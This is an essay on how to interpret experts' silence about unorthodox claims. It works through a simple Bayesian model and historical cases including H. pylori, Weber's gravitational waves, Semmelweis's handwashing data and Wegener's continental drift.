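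They did meet resistance. In 1983 Australia's society of gastroenterologists turned down Marshall's report for its annual meeting. But *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published letters from both men that June and their full paper a year later. They had found the bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including almost all of those with ulcers. Critics could reasonably answer that the bacteria might be settling in tissue that was already damaged. To show otherwise, Marshall drank a culture of them in 1984 and developed inflammation of the stomach, though not an ulcer.

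The better test was to kill the bacteria and see whether the ulcers came back. Marshall and his colleagues published such a trial in 1988. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 84 percent of the patients who still had the bacteria and 21 percent of those who no longer did. Other groups got similar results, and in February 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

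The field took about ten years from Marshall and Warren's full paper to official acceptance, and it spent much of that time running experiments. That was a long wait for people with ulcers, and many doctors went on prescribing acid-reducing drugs alone after 1994. But medicine usually takes about that long to accept a new cause for a common disease, and only trials could answer the critics' main objection. Marshall and Warren's colleagues doubted their claim and then tested it, which is what Polanyi and Trefil would say a healthy field does.

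The earlier history is less flattering to the mainstream. In 1954 an American doctor, Eddy Palmer, examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria, probably because his stain showed them poorly. Most specialists considered the question settled. A Greek physician, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958 and believed that he was curing them. He could not publish his results in a major journal, the Greek authorities fined him, and he died in 1980. Lykoudis had not identified a bacterium or run a controlled trial, so an editor who applied Polanyi's filter would have been right to reject his work, but would also have rejected a treatment that trials proved effective a quarter of a century later.

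### What the filter removes

Judging claims by their plausibility keeps the true ones that fit the current picture and tends to lose those that would change it most. Polanyi wrote that judging work by its plausibility and scientific value encourages conformity, while prizing originality encourages dissent, and he thought science needed both. He accepted that scientists would sometimes discourage or suppress good unorthodox work for a time, because otherwise the journals would contain so much trash that nobody could read them.

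Experts' judgments of plausibility are only as reliable as the knowledge behind them. Velikovsky contradicted the mechanics of the solar system, which astronomers had tested for more than two centuries and used to predict eclipses. Polanyi contradicted a belief about the forces between molecules, shortly before physicists rebuilt their theory of the atom. Experts found both claims implausible, but they had far better grounds for doubting Velikovsky's. How much experts' neglect counts against a claim therefore depends on which accepted belief the claim contradicts and how well that belief has been tested.

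It also matters who is harmed by a mistake. Polanyi could be generous about the neglect of his theory because he was the main person who suffered from it, and he had a distinguished career in other branches of chemistry. Neglecting a warning can harm many people outside the field. Scientific American's *Dissent in Science Is Essential--up to a Point*, an opinion piece by the neuroscientist Matthew Nolan, defends limits on how far scientists should engage with dissenters, and mentions the policies of South Africa's AIDS denialists as a reason. But Nolan also cites John Yudkin, who warned in 1972 that sugar was doing the harm that nutritionists blamed on fat. Nutritionists marginalised Yudkin for the rest of his life, and about 40 years passed before they widely acknowledged sugar's part in obesity. Nolan probably overstates how right Yudkin was, since few nutritionists would now put all the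 blame on sugar, but the people who ate it in the meantime had no say in which risk the field took.

### Whether evidence reopens the question

Defenders of the mainstream answer that such mistakes don't last. If a claim is true, evidence for it will keep turning up until the field has to reconsider, as it did for Polanyi, Wegener and Marshall. Neglect then only delays the claim's acceptance, which may be a fair trade for letting the field get on with its work.

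Price objects that evidence can do this only if someone is still looking, and that the reputation trap keeps people from looking. The three cases partly support him. In each, the decisive evidence came from work people were doing anyway, so none of them had to get a grant to study a discredited idea. London was applying quantum mechanics to the forces between molecules in general. Warren was examining routine hospital samples. Harry Hess, the Princeton geologist who helped revive continental drift, commanded a Navy transport ship in the Pacific during the war and, according to Inside Science, turned its sonar on the sea floor.

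So the defenders' answer is sound where ordinary research is likely to find the truth eventually. It is weaker for a claim that only a deliberate and unusual experiment could confirm, which is how Price sees cold fusion. It is weaker still for some warnings, because ordinary work can confirm them by causing the accident. NASA would eventually have launched the Space Shuttle on a cold day, and that would have shown whether its booster seals could fail in cold weather.

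## The case that the meaning of silence depends on the circumstances

Price and Polanyi may both be right, about different claims. Physicists ignored Lord Rayleigh's hydrogen experiments because they didn't believe the result, and at least some physicists avoid cold fusion because it could hurt their careers. In both cases, an outsider sees a claim with no published reply. On the third view, the outsider has to know why nobody replied before drawing a conclusion. A small model shows how much the reason matters.

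### Confirmed, refuted or unanswered

Suppose that ten years after someone makes a claim, experts have either confirmed it, refuted it or published nothing about it. Suppose also that experts who do answer get it right. Let c be the probability that they confirm the claim if it is true, and r the probability that they refute it if it is false. A true claim then goes unanswered with probability 1 − c and a false one with probability 1 − r, so the likelihood ratio of silence is

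(1 − c) / (1 − r)

The formula shows that the value of silence as evidence depends as much on c, the chance that experts would confirm a true claim, as on r, the chance that they would refute a false one. People who argue about silence usually consider only r. Silence counts against a claim if c is greater than r, and in its favour if c is less than r. If the two are equal, silence is not evidence either way, however long it lasts.

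Take a claim with a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose experts can see the flaw in a false claim by reading it but usually don't write it up. They refute 20 percent of false claims and confirm 60 percent of true ones, which interest them more. Silence then has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is false and 0.4 if it is true. Silence therefore halves the odds that the claim is true, to 1 to 18, which is a probability of about 5 percent.

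Now suppose any laboratory can test the claim in an afternoon. Experts settle most such claims, and the few still unanswered are mostly ones that nobody got round to testing. Silence has a probability of 0.20 if the claim is false and 0.18 if it is true. The ratio is 0.9, so the probability that the claim is true stays near 9 percent.

Finally, suppose no test exists, or the test costs more than anyone will pay, or the subject has fallen into a reputation trap. Experts would then leave 95 percent of both true and false claims unanswered. The ratio is 1, so the probability remains 10 percent.

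| Reason for silence | Silence if true | Silence if false | Ratio | Unanswered, of 1,000 claims | Chance that an unanswered claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts see the flaw and don't write it up | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 760 | 5% |
| A cheap test exists | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 198 | 9% |
| Everyone keeps quiet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 950 | 10% |

A cheap test helps mainly by reducing the number of unanswered claims. If 100 of 1,000 claims are true, the cheap test leaves only 18 of the true ones unanswered. When silence is the norm, 95 of them go unanswered, and nobody can tell them from the 855 false claims that also go unanswered.

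### Pressure to keep quiet

The ratio is exactly 1 only if the pressure discourages both kinds of answer equally. A bad reputation may discourage confirmation more, because a scientist who confirms a discredited claim risks his career, while one who refutes it risks wasting his time. If experts refute 20 percent of the false claims but confirm only 5 percent of the true ones, the ratio is about 1.2 and silence raises the probability from 10 to about 12 percent. So even if Price is right about the reputation trap, silence is only slight evidence for the claim.

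Pressure can also distort the 10 percent. In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, Joshi imagines three engineers who look after a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know that the materials and structural design are good. One also knows that rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that an outlet pipe is poorly maintained. Each has two reasons to think the dam will hold and one to think it will break, so each decides that it is safe and keeps the problem he knows about to himself. If they shared what they knew, and the reasons carried equal weight, they would have three reasons to expect a break and two against it.

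Joshi concludes that anyone who knows about such pressure should be less confident in the accepted view, even without knowing what people are holding back. Someone who asked these engineers how likely the dam was to break would get too low a figure. Their silence would not change that figure, but knowing why they were silent would be a reason to distrust it.

### Surviving a test

Defenders of an unanswered claim often say that nobody has refuted it, which can be true whether experts tested the claim carefully or never read it. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten false claims and never fails a true one. A claim with a 10 percent chance of being true would have about a 53 percent chance after passing this test, and about a 92 percent chance after passing a second, independent test of the same quality. On the earlier figures, silence from experts who are avoiding the subject would leave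 the probability at 10 percent, or raise it to about 12 percent if they are more reluctant to confirm the claim than to refute it.

John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, partly recognised this. He thought people may presume an opinion true when, "with every opportunity for contesting it, it has not been refuted", and he said that even our best-founded beliefs rest on a standing invitation to prove them wrong. But he treated a belief that nobody has tried to disprove much like one that people have tried and failed to disprove. The opportunity to contest an opinion matters only if someone has a reason to use it, and hardly anyone looks for the flaw in an obscure pamphlet, even though everyone is free to.

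A test also has to be good at catching false claims. If it catches only one in ten, passing it raises a claim's probability from 10 to about 11 percent, which is hardly better than silence. A test can also count against a true claim. Palmer's 1954 survey of stomach samples seemed to show that there were no bacteria in the stomach, and the model's assumption that experts answer correctly would have been wrong in that case.

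A claim's proponents can also be silent, in that they never produce a good argument for it. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) uses Bayes' rule to show that, under certain conditions, this silence counts against the claim. It should count more against ESP, which researchers have studied for decades, than against a danger that someone noticed last year.

### What to find out about each case

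The model turns a general argument about trusting experts into questions about a particular claim. To know what silence meant, a historian has to find out:

- what a test would have cost in money and time, and whether the result would have settled the matter;
- who had the skill, equipment and access to run it;
- what someone who answered, for or against, stood to gain or lose;
- whether experts had already looked at the claim privately, and what they had concluded.

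Scientists' answers in interviews can be very different from the impression the journals give. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. In 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins travelled around North America to interview scientists about this and three other subjects, and he returned in 1975 to ask why they had changed their minds. Collins (2011) recalls in *Gravity's Ghost* that by about 1975 no one believed Weber had seen the waves.

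Weber kept publishing positive results. Collins (1999), in *Tantalus and the Aliens*, found that physicists ignored the earliest and latest of these papers. He thinks this was reasonable because the argument had moved to conferences and other informal settings, as it normally does when a controversy matures. The German physicist Peter Kafka had argued with Weber at a conference in Copenhagen in 1971, and the next year he wrote an essay called "Are Weber's Pulses Illegal". In an interview on Cardiff University's *KAFKA on the conference circuit* page, he recalls that Weber introduced him at lunch that summer as the man who had called Weber a fraud, though Kafka says he had not.

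Between about 1985 and 1995, however, prominent scientists attacked Weber's papers in leading journals. Collins attributes this partly to worry about funding for LIGO, a far larger detector that physicists wanted to build. The critics had thought Weber was wrong all along, so a change of opinion about his evidence explains little about why they had been silent or why they spoke up. The physicist Richard Garwin also wrote to the National Science Foundation suggesting that it stop funding Weber's project, and Inside Science reports that Weber lost his main funding in 1987. A historian who read only the journals would miss such letters. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, but they were far too weak for Weber's equipment to detect.

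Weber's case is close to the one in which experts see the flaw and don't write it up, though they had written up some of it earlier. But Nautilus reports that Weber had an unusual explanation of why his detectors might be more sensitive than others believed, and a physicist who had given up on his measurements had not necessarily examined it. So the historian also needs to know which of Weber's arguments the experts had examined.

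### Choosing the numbers

The model's weakness is that c and r are hard to know at the time, and people can choose them to get the answer they want without making an arithmetic error. If a skeptic picks a ratio of 0.5, silence lowers a claim's probability from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If a sympathiser who thinks experts love refuting nonsense picks a ratio of 3, silence raises it to 25 percent.

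Historians have the same trouble when they infer from an old document's silence that something didn't happen. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, quotes John Lange, who wrote in 1966 that it may be impossible to tell even whether the relevant probability is "favorable or unfavorable". Milstead proposes breaking the probability into steps, following the philosopher Timothy McGrew, and trying a range of values for each. McGrew asks how likely it is that an author would have noticed the event, that he would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived.

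Milstead applies this to Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Cassels argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never mentions Papias knowing them, and that the Gospels therefore either did not yet exist or had no authority. This silence is strong evidence only if, had the Gospels been authoritative, Papias and Eusebius would both probably have noticed and recorded their authority, and both records would probably have survived. Milstead's probabilities for these steps, which are mostly generous to Cassels, multiply to about 0.036. On that estimate, if Cassels had an even chance of being right before the silence was considered, the silence raises it only to about 51 percent.

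One of the figures looks wrong, because Milstead gives Eusebius's record a 25 percent chance of surviving, although his history did survive. Changing it to 100 percent gives Cassels about 54 percent, which still leaves his argument weak. Testing a conclusion with the other side's figures is a good way to handle disputed numbers, since a conclusion that still holds is fairly safe.

The same steps apply to expert replies. For an outsider to learn that a claim is false, a competent expert has to notice it, find the flaw and publish it, and the outsider has to come across the publication. If each step has a 90 percent chance, r is about 66 percent, and if each has a 67 percent chance, r is about 20 percent. Levy's rule that a good objection would have been answered by now depends on the last step, because the news has to reach the public. He takes this idea from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg.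 In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Poverty had in fact fallen sharply, but the change had received little coverage.

Levy also argues that anyone with good reason to trust the experts has good reason to think they would have addressed any objection worth addressing, and changed their minds if it was sound. In the model's terms, trusting them already means believing that c is high. Silence therefore can't reassure someone who doubts the experts themselves. Levy concedes that a person who uses his rule to dismiss a good objection to bad science may feel just as justified as one who uses it to dismiss a bad objection to good science.

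People interpreting silence can also overlook a reason for it. Young and colleagues' model closely predicted what people inferred from a politician's silence, but it did worse in a second experiment set in an office, where participants judged whether an employee had done something wrong after a colleague said nothing when asked. The model predicted that an enemy's silence would suggest innocence, most strongly when the two worked together every day and the question came at an official inquiry. Participants instead inferred innocence more strongly when the colleague rarely saw the employee and the question came at a party. The researchers suspect that people expected workers not to inform on each other, but they could not build a version of the model that produced this result.

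In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer doubts that probabilities explain how scientists use missing evidence. He points out that geologists who study the distant past often don't expect to find evidence even for a true hypothesis. He argues that its absence is useful because it leads them to investigate related assumptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the Read the Sequences website answers part of this by arguing that failing to see something unlikely is still evidence, though very weak. Brewer's suggestion still suits neglected warnings, because a silence that barely changes the odds can prompt someone to ask whether the experts ever looked.

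Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range for c and r. Referees' reports, grant reviews and private letters may show whether experts examined a claim and what they thought of it. A historian can also check how often the same field answered similar claims whose truth is now known, and whether experts spoke up once their incentives changed, as they did with Weber. Estimates made before the outcome is known are more trustworthy, because it is easy to decide afterward that a vindicated scientist's critics were protecting their careers. Anyone judging a current warning has no archive to consult, but can do what Collins did in 1972 and ask the experts, preferably in confidence, whether they have read the argument and where they think it fails.

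## Semmelweis and handwashing

Historians can ask about Ignaz Semmelweis's critics what Collins asked about Weber's, because the doctors of Vienna's General Hospital left death counts, letters and published arguments. The record is more complicated than the popular story, in which a doctor proves that handwashing saves mothers and nobody listens.

### The two clinics

The hospital's maternity department, then the largest in the world, had two clinics. In October 1840 an imperial decree sent all the male medical students to the first clinic and all the student midwives to the second. The clinics took turns admitting patients for 24 hours at a time, except that the first also took a 48-hour turn each weekend. So a woman's clinic depended mostly on the day she went into labour.

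Many of these women died of childbed fever, an infection that mothers catch during or soon after birth. The death counts below come from *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (Semmelweis, 2008), a translated extract from the book he dated 1861. The percentages are calculated from his counts.

| Year | First clinic, deaths of births | Rate | Second clinic, deaths of births | Rate |
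|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 237 of 3,036 | 7.8% | 86 of 2,442 | 3.5% |
| 1842 | 518 of 3,287 | 15.8% | 202 of 2,659 | 7.6% |
| 1843 | 274 of 3,060 | 9.0% | 164 of 2,739 | 6.0% |
| 1844 | 260 of 3,157 | 8.2% | 68 of 2,956 | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 241 of 3,492 | 6.9% | 66 of 3,241 | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 | 11.4% | 105 of 3,754 | 2.8% |
| 1847 | 176 of 3,490 | 5.0% | 32 of 3,306 | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 | 1.3% | 43 of 3,219 | 1.3% |

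From 1841 to 1846, 9.9 percent of patients died in the first clinic and 3.9 percent in the second. (Semmelweis printed 3.38 for the second, an error for 3.88.) The true gap was wider, because in bad periods the first clinic moved its sick patients to the general hospital, which counted their deaths as its own.

The James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth*, by the historian Irvine Loudon, describes the alternating admissions as an accidental controlled trial, large enough to rule out chance. That is right, but the usual statistical tests would overstate the certainty because childbed fever deaths came in clusters. A cruder test, which only compares which clinic was worse each year, avoids this problem. If the two clinics had been equally dangerous, the first would have had the higher death rate in all six years only one time in 64.

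### The explanations he ruled out

Semmelweis became assistant to Johann Klein, the professor in charge of the first clinic, in 1846. Doctors of the time blamed childbed fever on the weather, unspecified influences from the earth and the heavens, overcrowding, and patients' fear or shame at being examined by men. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, describe how he examined these explanations. The two clinics had the same weather, and the second was more crowded. A priest rang a bell as he walked through the first clinic's rooms to reach dying patients, which might have terrified the others, so Semmelweis asked him to stop. The death rate did not change.

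He also had women in the first clinic give birth on their sides, as women in the second did, though he compared himself to a drowning man grasping at a straw. The authorities had already swapped the two clinics' wards, and the deaths followed the first clinic to its new rooms, which was good evidence that the cause was something the staff did or brought with them.

Other facts puzzled Semmelweis. Women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital seldom fell ill, while those whose labour lasted more than a day in the first clinic almost always died. Newborns died with the same organ damage as their mothers.

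In March 1847 Semmelweis learned that Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, had died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. The report of Kolletschka's own autopsy described the same inflammation that Semmelweis had seen in the mothers and babies. He concluded that they had all died of one disease, which the knife had carried from a corpse into Kolletschka's blood. Doctors and students left the autopsy room with its smell still on their hands and examined women in labour in the first clinic. The student midwives did no autopsies. Women with long labours had more of these examinations, and women who gave birth in the street had none.

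### Chlorine washing

In the middle of May 1847 Semmelweis began making everyone wash in a chlorine solution before entering the labour ward. He soon changed to chlorinated lime, which was cheaper. These were the first clinic's monthly death rates:

| Month | 1847 | 1848 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| February | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| March | 3.6% | 0 |
| April | about 18% | 0.7% |
| May | 12.2% | 1.0% |
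| June | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| July | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| August | 1.9% | 0 |
| September | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| October | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| November | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| December | 2.9% | 1.3% |

In October 1847 the doctors first examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb, then washed only with soap before examining the others. Eleven of the twelve women then in labour died. Semmelweis decided that decaying matter from a living patient was as dangerous as matter from a corpse, and required handwashing with chlorine after any examination that might have soiled the hands. The next month he blamed another cluster of deaths on the air around a woman with an infected knee, and began isolating such patients.

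In 1848, the death rate for the two clinics together was the lowest since 1822, the year before the hospital introduced routine autopsies for teaching. The 1847 figures are less impressive, because deaths were almost as rare from January to March, before anyone washed in chlorine, as they were after washing began. Semmelweis's theory can explain this. Another doctor held his post that winter, and the death rate rose sharply soon after Semmelweis, who said that few obstetricians had examined as many corpses as he had, returned on 20 March. But a critic could take the same months as a sign that the disease came and went by itself.

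### What his colleagues heard

Semmelweis published nothing at first, so his friend Ferdinand von Hebra, a Viennese dermatologist, announced the discovery in the journal of the city's medical society in December 1847. The following April he compared it to Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine. Both times he asked the heads of maternity hospitals to report whether their own results confirmed it. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, know of no response to either request.

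Hebra also weakened the case by claiming that washing had cut the death rate from 18 percent to 2.45 percent. He based the first figure on only the worst weeks of spring 1847, and the full record showed that the clinic's rate had been under 4 percent in March.

Josef Skoda, a leading physician at the hospital, lectured on the discovery to Vienna's Academy of Sciences in October 1849. Gustav Michaelis, who directed the maternity hospital in Kiel, was an early supporter abroad. Michaelis's assistant wrote to him that the improvement had followed the washing, but that one could not yet say with certainty that the washing had caused it. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, had visited the clinic in the first weeks of washing, and in April 1849 he published its annual death rates through 1848. Lynøe and colleagues write that the 1848 results did not appear until 1861, but Wieger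 had already published the yearly total.

Many British doctors already believed that childbed fever was contagious, as Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen had argued in 1795 after tracing cases to particular doctors and midwives, and they thought Semmelweis had belatedly reached the same view. But a contagious disease passes from one patient to another, and Semmelweis thought that women could get childbed fever from a corpse or a cancer when nobody near them had it. A doctor who misunderstood him this way would avoid going from one childbed fever patient to the next but might still go straight from an autopsy to a birth.

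### The objections

Klein attributed the improvement to natural variation, and the *Gazette médicale de Paris* made the same objection to Wieger's figures in 1850. Its editors wrote that the theory did not follow from the facts, because epidemics of childbed fever were unpredictable and the fall might have had some other cause, but they did not call the theory false. This objection was reasonable in December 1847, since monthly death rates in 1841 alone had ranged from under 1 percent to over 22 percent. It was much weaker by 1850, after a full year of low rates and after the gap between the clinics had vanished when one of them changed its practice.

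Carl Levy, a professor of obstetrics in Copenhagen, also suspected a statistical fluctuation. He added that the trace of matter under a doctor's fingernails was too little to kill anyone. His reply appeared in Danish in 1848, and Semmelweis learned of it only ten years later. Levy's objection about quantity made sense when doctors thought of the cause as a poison, since nobody had shown that it could be alive and multiply in the body. But he still had to explain how so little matter had killed Kolletschka, who died of a pricked finger.

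A third objection was to Semmelweis's claim that every case of childbed fever had the same cause, decaying animal matter. He eventually made this part of the definition of the disease. Doctors at the time generally defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage it did to the body, and expected it to have many causes. Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant, listed 30 causes of childbed fever, with infection from corpses as the 28th. Braun still gave it almost a third of his discussion, and recommended washing and keeping students away from patients on days when they had handled corpses. He was right to doubt that every case had the same cause, but doctors could accept handwashing without believing that.

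One critic, Ede Birly, the professor of obstetrics in Pest, blamed childbed fever on the bowels and prescribed purgatives. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, a recent article on Semmelweis's campaign for hand hygiene, quotes the Philadelphia obstetrician Charles Meigs, who rejected contagion and asked why it should harm only women who were pregnant or had just given birth. Semmelweis could have answered that birth leaves wounds and that Kolletschka had one too. The Classics of Medicine Library's *Notes from the Editors*, which introduce a 1981 edition of Semmelweis's book, also list the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow among the critics. Virchow's opposition carried a lot of weight because he was the most influential pathologist in Europe.

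### Thirteen years without a book

Semmelweis tried to answer the objection about natural variation with animal experiments. In 1849 he put infected matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven developed damage like that in the dead mothers. He had to stop when his collaborator ran into trouble. The physiologist Ernst Brücke repeated the experiments in 1850 with unclear results, and advised that only more clinical trials could settle the question. By then Semmelweis had no clinic to run them in, because Klein had not renewed his appointment in March 1849.

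Semmelweis first described his findings publicly in a lecture to Vienna's medical society in May 1850, and left the city abruptly that October. In Pest, now part of Budapest, he took over a maternity ward at St Rochus Hospital. The Classics of Medicine Library gives the ward's death rate from childbed fever over the following years as 0.85 percent. This was a second success for the method, though a small one, and Semmelweis was again in charge.

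Semmelweis began publishing articles on the subject only in 1857, and his book came out in late 1860. Some of its more than 500 pages are clear, but many are filled with tables and attacks on his critics. He followed it with open letters accusing professors of obstetrics of murder. In 1865 his friends took him to an asylum, where he died two weeks later at 47.

### After he left Vienna

Semmelweis believed that Braun had let the washing lapse. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, checked this against Braun's own monthly figures. In the 22 months of washing under Semmelweis, 2.19 percent of the first clinic's patients died. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, the clinic had 66 more deaths than that rate would have produced. A return to the death rates of 1846 would have meant about 2,200 more. Jadraque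 and Carter infer that Braun kept the washing going, as he said he did.

They also found that Semmelweis had unfairly compared Braun's whole period with his own best year. Braun's best twelve months were as good as Semmelweis's.

Lynøe and colleagues report that the first clinic's death rate rose to 9.1 percent in 1854, and they think the staff were washing only half-heartedly. Loudon's totals for 1848 to 1859 give 3.6 percent for the first clinic and 3.1 percent for the second, which was the midwives' clinic. The first clinic's rate over those years was about a third of what it had been before 1847, but nearly three times its 1848 rate. The gap between the clinics stayed small, which suggests that whatever drove the later deaths affected both. Poor washing after autopsies would not have affected the midwives' clinic unless it had changed its habits too.

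### Why historians disagree

Early biographers blamed Semmelweis's colleagues for the rejection of his ideas. *Semmelweiss* (1910), a review of William Sinclair's biography, describes official prejudice and professional jealousy. The surgeon Sherwin Nuland thought Semmelweis brought the rejection on himself by presenting his ideas with "passionate arrogance". Jadraque and Carter doubt this. A friend from his Vienna years called him a "jolly companion", and they cite a recent biographer who dates the first signs of his mental illness to about 1857, long after he had left the city. His angry open letters also date from these later years, so they can't explain why his ideas had been rejected by 1850.

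K. Codell Carter, a philosopher who translated the book, thinks Semmelweis's contemporaries could hardly make sense of a disease defined by its cause. He found that through 1860 everyone who responded to Semmelweis either rejected the central claim or failed to understand it. Even Skoda and the pathologist Karl Rokitansky, usually counted as allies, never mentioned Semmelweis in their lectures or publications after he left Vienna. Carter suspects they had used Semmelweis's results mainly to attack Klein and the older professors.

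Philosophers of science have long treated Semmelweis as a model of good reasoning, following Carl Hempel, who used him to illustrate how scientists test hypotheses. That view makes it puzzling that so many doctors rejected his theory. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), Dana Tulodziecki argues that he was not the excellent reasoner these philosophers took him for, and that recognizing this removes the puzzle. One of her arguments is that he twice insisted on a single cause, and was wrong both times, before arriving at his final theory.

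Kadar and Croft answer that this has no basis in fact. Semmelweis revised his views in the autumn of 1847 but never published the earlier versions, so they could not have damaged his credibility. They also reject an older explanation, that his friends had reported only corpses as a source of infection. Hebra and Wieger both mentioned other sources, and Wieger described a midwife who had infected many women with one dirty sponge. Kadar and Croft argue that the main objection was the one Klein and the Paris editors made, that an improvement after the washing did not prove that the washing had caused it. Raphael Scholl's *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (2012) also defends Semmelweis's reasoning.

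Tulodziecki is probably wrong about why doctors rejected Semmelweis, but she has a point about the flaws in his reasoning. He wrote that after handwashing began in 1847 the first clinic's death rate fell below the second's, although his own figures were 3.0 percent for the first clinic from June to December and 1.0 percent for the second over the year. His definition of childbed fever also ruled out counterexamples in advance. But his reasoning was strongest when he compared the two clinics, and that was the part his colleagues most needed to get right.

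The two main explanations for why Semmelweis was rejected can both be true, because they apply to different people. Klein and the Paris editors doubted that handwashing worked, while Braun used it but disputed Semmelweis's theory.

### The "Semmelweis reflex"

The phrase "Semmelweis reflex" now means automatically rejecting new evidence because it contradicts existing beliefs. Its origin is uncertain. The American writer Robert Anton Wilson used it and gave a mocking definition by Timothy Leary, the psychologist and LSD advocate, in which primates form a mob to punish an important discovery. The phrase is based more on the legend than on the hospital's records. *Reverse gullibility and scientific evidence* (1996), a medical journal article, says that Semmelweis cut deaths from 18 percent to almost 1 percent and that his profession drove him to his death. The 18 percent is Hebra's misleading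 figure, taken from a single outbreak.

Loudon dates the revival of Semmelweis's reputation to 1887, when a Hungarian doctor published a paper about him. Doctors had by then accepted that bacteria cause disease, which made it easy to see him as a martyr. Klein, Levy and Braun gave reasons for opposing him, some of them good, so "reflex" is a poor description of their response.

### Ignored, rejected or misunderstood

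The hospital directors who left Hebra's requests unanswered ignored Semmelweis, the British contagionists misunderstood him, and the men with the most power over his career rejected him. His own department still kept much of his handwashing practice. Bacteriology later showed that he was right about washing but wrong about the cause of the disease, which is living germs rather than decaying matter. Under the earlier model, an outsider could learn little from the doctors outside Vienna who stayed silent, because few of them had tried the washing.

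The death toll from the delay is hard to estimate. If the first clinic had kept to its 1848 death rate through 1859, it would have had about 1,100 fewer deaths, or about 660 fewer at the average rate under Semmelweis. Elsewhere the delay lasted until the 1880s, when obstetricians adopted the antiseptic methods that Joseph Lister had developed for surgery without having heard of Semmelweis. A hospital with 1,000 births a year that could have cut its death rate from 5 percent to 1.3 percent in 1850, but did so only in 1880, would have lost about 1,100 women unnecessarily, and 30 such hospitals would have lost about 33,000. The figures for these hospitals are invented, and not every hospital would have done as well as Vienna in 1848, but a toll in the tens of thousands is plausible.

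A hospital could have tested the claim cheaply, using chlorinated lime, basins and the death register it already kept. If a hospital with 1,000 births a year and an 8 percent death rate had assigned women alternately to staff who washed and staff who did not, it could have expected six or seven deaths in the first group and about 40 in the second within a year. A small hospital would have had more trouble, because one infected patient could obscure the difference. But Franz Kiwisch of Würzburg, who was not convinced, had lost 26 percent of his patients to childbed fever in 1846, and at that rate a trial would have given him an answer quickly.

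The test could also be painful, since a doctor who ran it might learn that he had been killing his patients. Semmelweis wrote that only God knew how many women he had sent to early graves. Michaelis reportedly killed himself after concluding that he had infected his own niece.

Doctors in Vienna could have run an even easier test using only existing records. Skoda persuaded the medical faculty to appoint a commission to compare monthly deaths with lists of the assistants and students on duty. Autopsy records going back to 1828 could then have shown whether more women died when those men did more dissecting. Klein, whom the faculty had left off the commission, protested to the ministry, which stopped the commission before it began work.

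## Continental drift

Semmelweis's critics could have tested his warning easily. Alfred Wegener's critics had no easy way to test his claim to have discovered that the continents move, because most of the evidence that finally settled the question lay under the ocean.

### Wegener's evidence

Wegener was a German meteorologist. In the third edition of *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane* (*The Origin of Continents and Oceans*; Wegener, 1922), he recalls noticing on a world map in 1910 how well the two coasts of the Atlantic match. He thought a connection improbable and dropped the idea. In the autumn of 1911 he came across a report about fossils that seemed to show a former land link between Brazil and Africa, and in January 1912 he presented his theory at a meeting in Frankfurt.

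The eastern corner of Brazil fits the bend in the African coast at Cameroon, and south of there each bulge on one side faces a bay of the same size on the other. Wegener argued that the rocks match too. The folded mountains of the South African Cape, for example, seem to continue in the hills near Buenos Aires. Related fossil animals and plants turn up on continents that oceans now separate. He also pointed out that Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, had once been tropical, and that about 300 million years ago ice had covered parts of South America, Africa, India and Australia. That ice age is very hard to explain if the continents have always been where they are now, but easy to explain if these lands once lay together near the South Pole.

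Other geologists explained the fossils with land bridges that had supposedly sunk into the ocean after animals crossed them. Wegener objected that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser material below. Under this principle, called isostasy, a continent could no more sink than an iceberg could. If the lands had once been joined and nothing between them had sunk, they must have moved apart.

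### Greenland's longitude

Wegener thought his theory had an advantage over its rivals because astronomers could test it by measuring whether longitudes were changing. He calculated how fast each continent should be moving by dividing the distance it had travelled by the time since it broke away. He believed Greenland had separated from Europe only 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, which meant Sabine Island, off its east coast, should be moving at 11 to 21 metres a year.

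Expeditions measured longitude in north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907. J. P. Koch, who made the last measurement, compared the three and found that Greenland had apparently moved 420 metres west in the first interval and 1,190 metres in the second, or 9 and then 32 metres a year. He put the typical error of each measurement at between 124 and 256 metres, and concluded that such errors could not explain the change. In 1921 a critic named Burmeister replied that error estimates based on a limited number of observations can be much too small. Wegener conceded the point in theory but thought Burmeister had overstated it.

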